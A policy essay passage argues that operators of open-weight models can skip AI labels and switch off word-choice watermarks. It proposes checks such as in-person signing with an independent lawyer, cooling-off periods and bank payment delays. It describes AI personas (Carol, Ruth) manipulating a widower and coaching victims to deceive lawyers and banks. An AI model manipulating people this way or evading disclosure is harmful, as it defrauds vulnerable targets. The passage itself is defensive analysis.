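A determined operator with an open-weight model will not label its agents. The operator can also switch off any watermark that works by nudging the choice of words, because it controls the software that picks the words. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to anyone who builds an open-source system that talks to people, but the European Commission only encourages those who publish a model on its own to add marks.

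Such an operator still has to get something from its targets, and institutions can add checks at that point without knowing who or what has been talking to the targets. A court could require each resident to sign a settlement in person after an hour with an independent lawyer. At $200 an hour, this would cost 2 per cent of a $10,000 claim. The lawyer could ask the widower who had advised him and whether he had ever met her. Giving residents two weeks to change their minds would cost even less. Banks can delay a large first payment to a stranger and phone the customer.

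These checks work equally well against Carol because they don't depend on anyone recognising AI. An operator can still prepare its targets for them. Fraudsters already coach victims to lie to their banks, and Ruth could warn the widower that the lawyer earns more if he refuses to sign. But the operator would then have to persuade him to deceive someone in person, which is harder than persuading him to click a button.

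Such checks are much harder to apply to elections. Officials can't ask voters who advised them before handing over a ballot, and because ballots are secret, voters can't withdraw their votes two weeks later. Protection against artificial persons in politics has to come earlier, by examining the accounts and money behind a campaign. Operators who use an open-weight model can still be detected this way, but governments and platform owners may not want to look.
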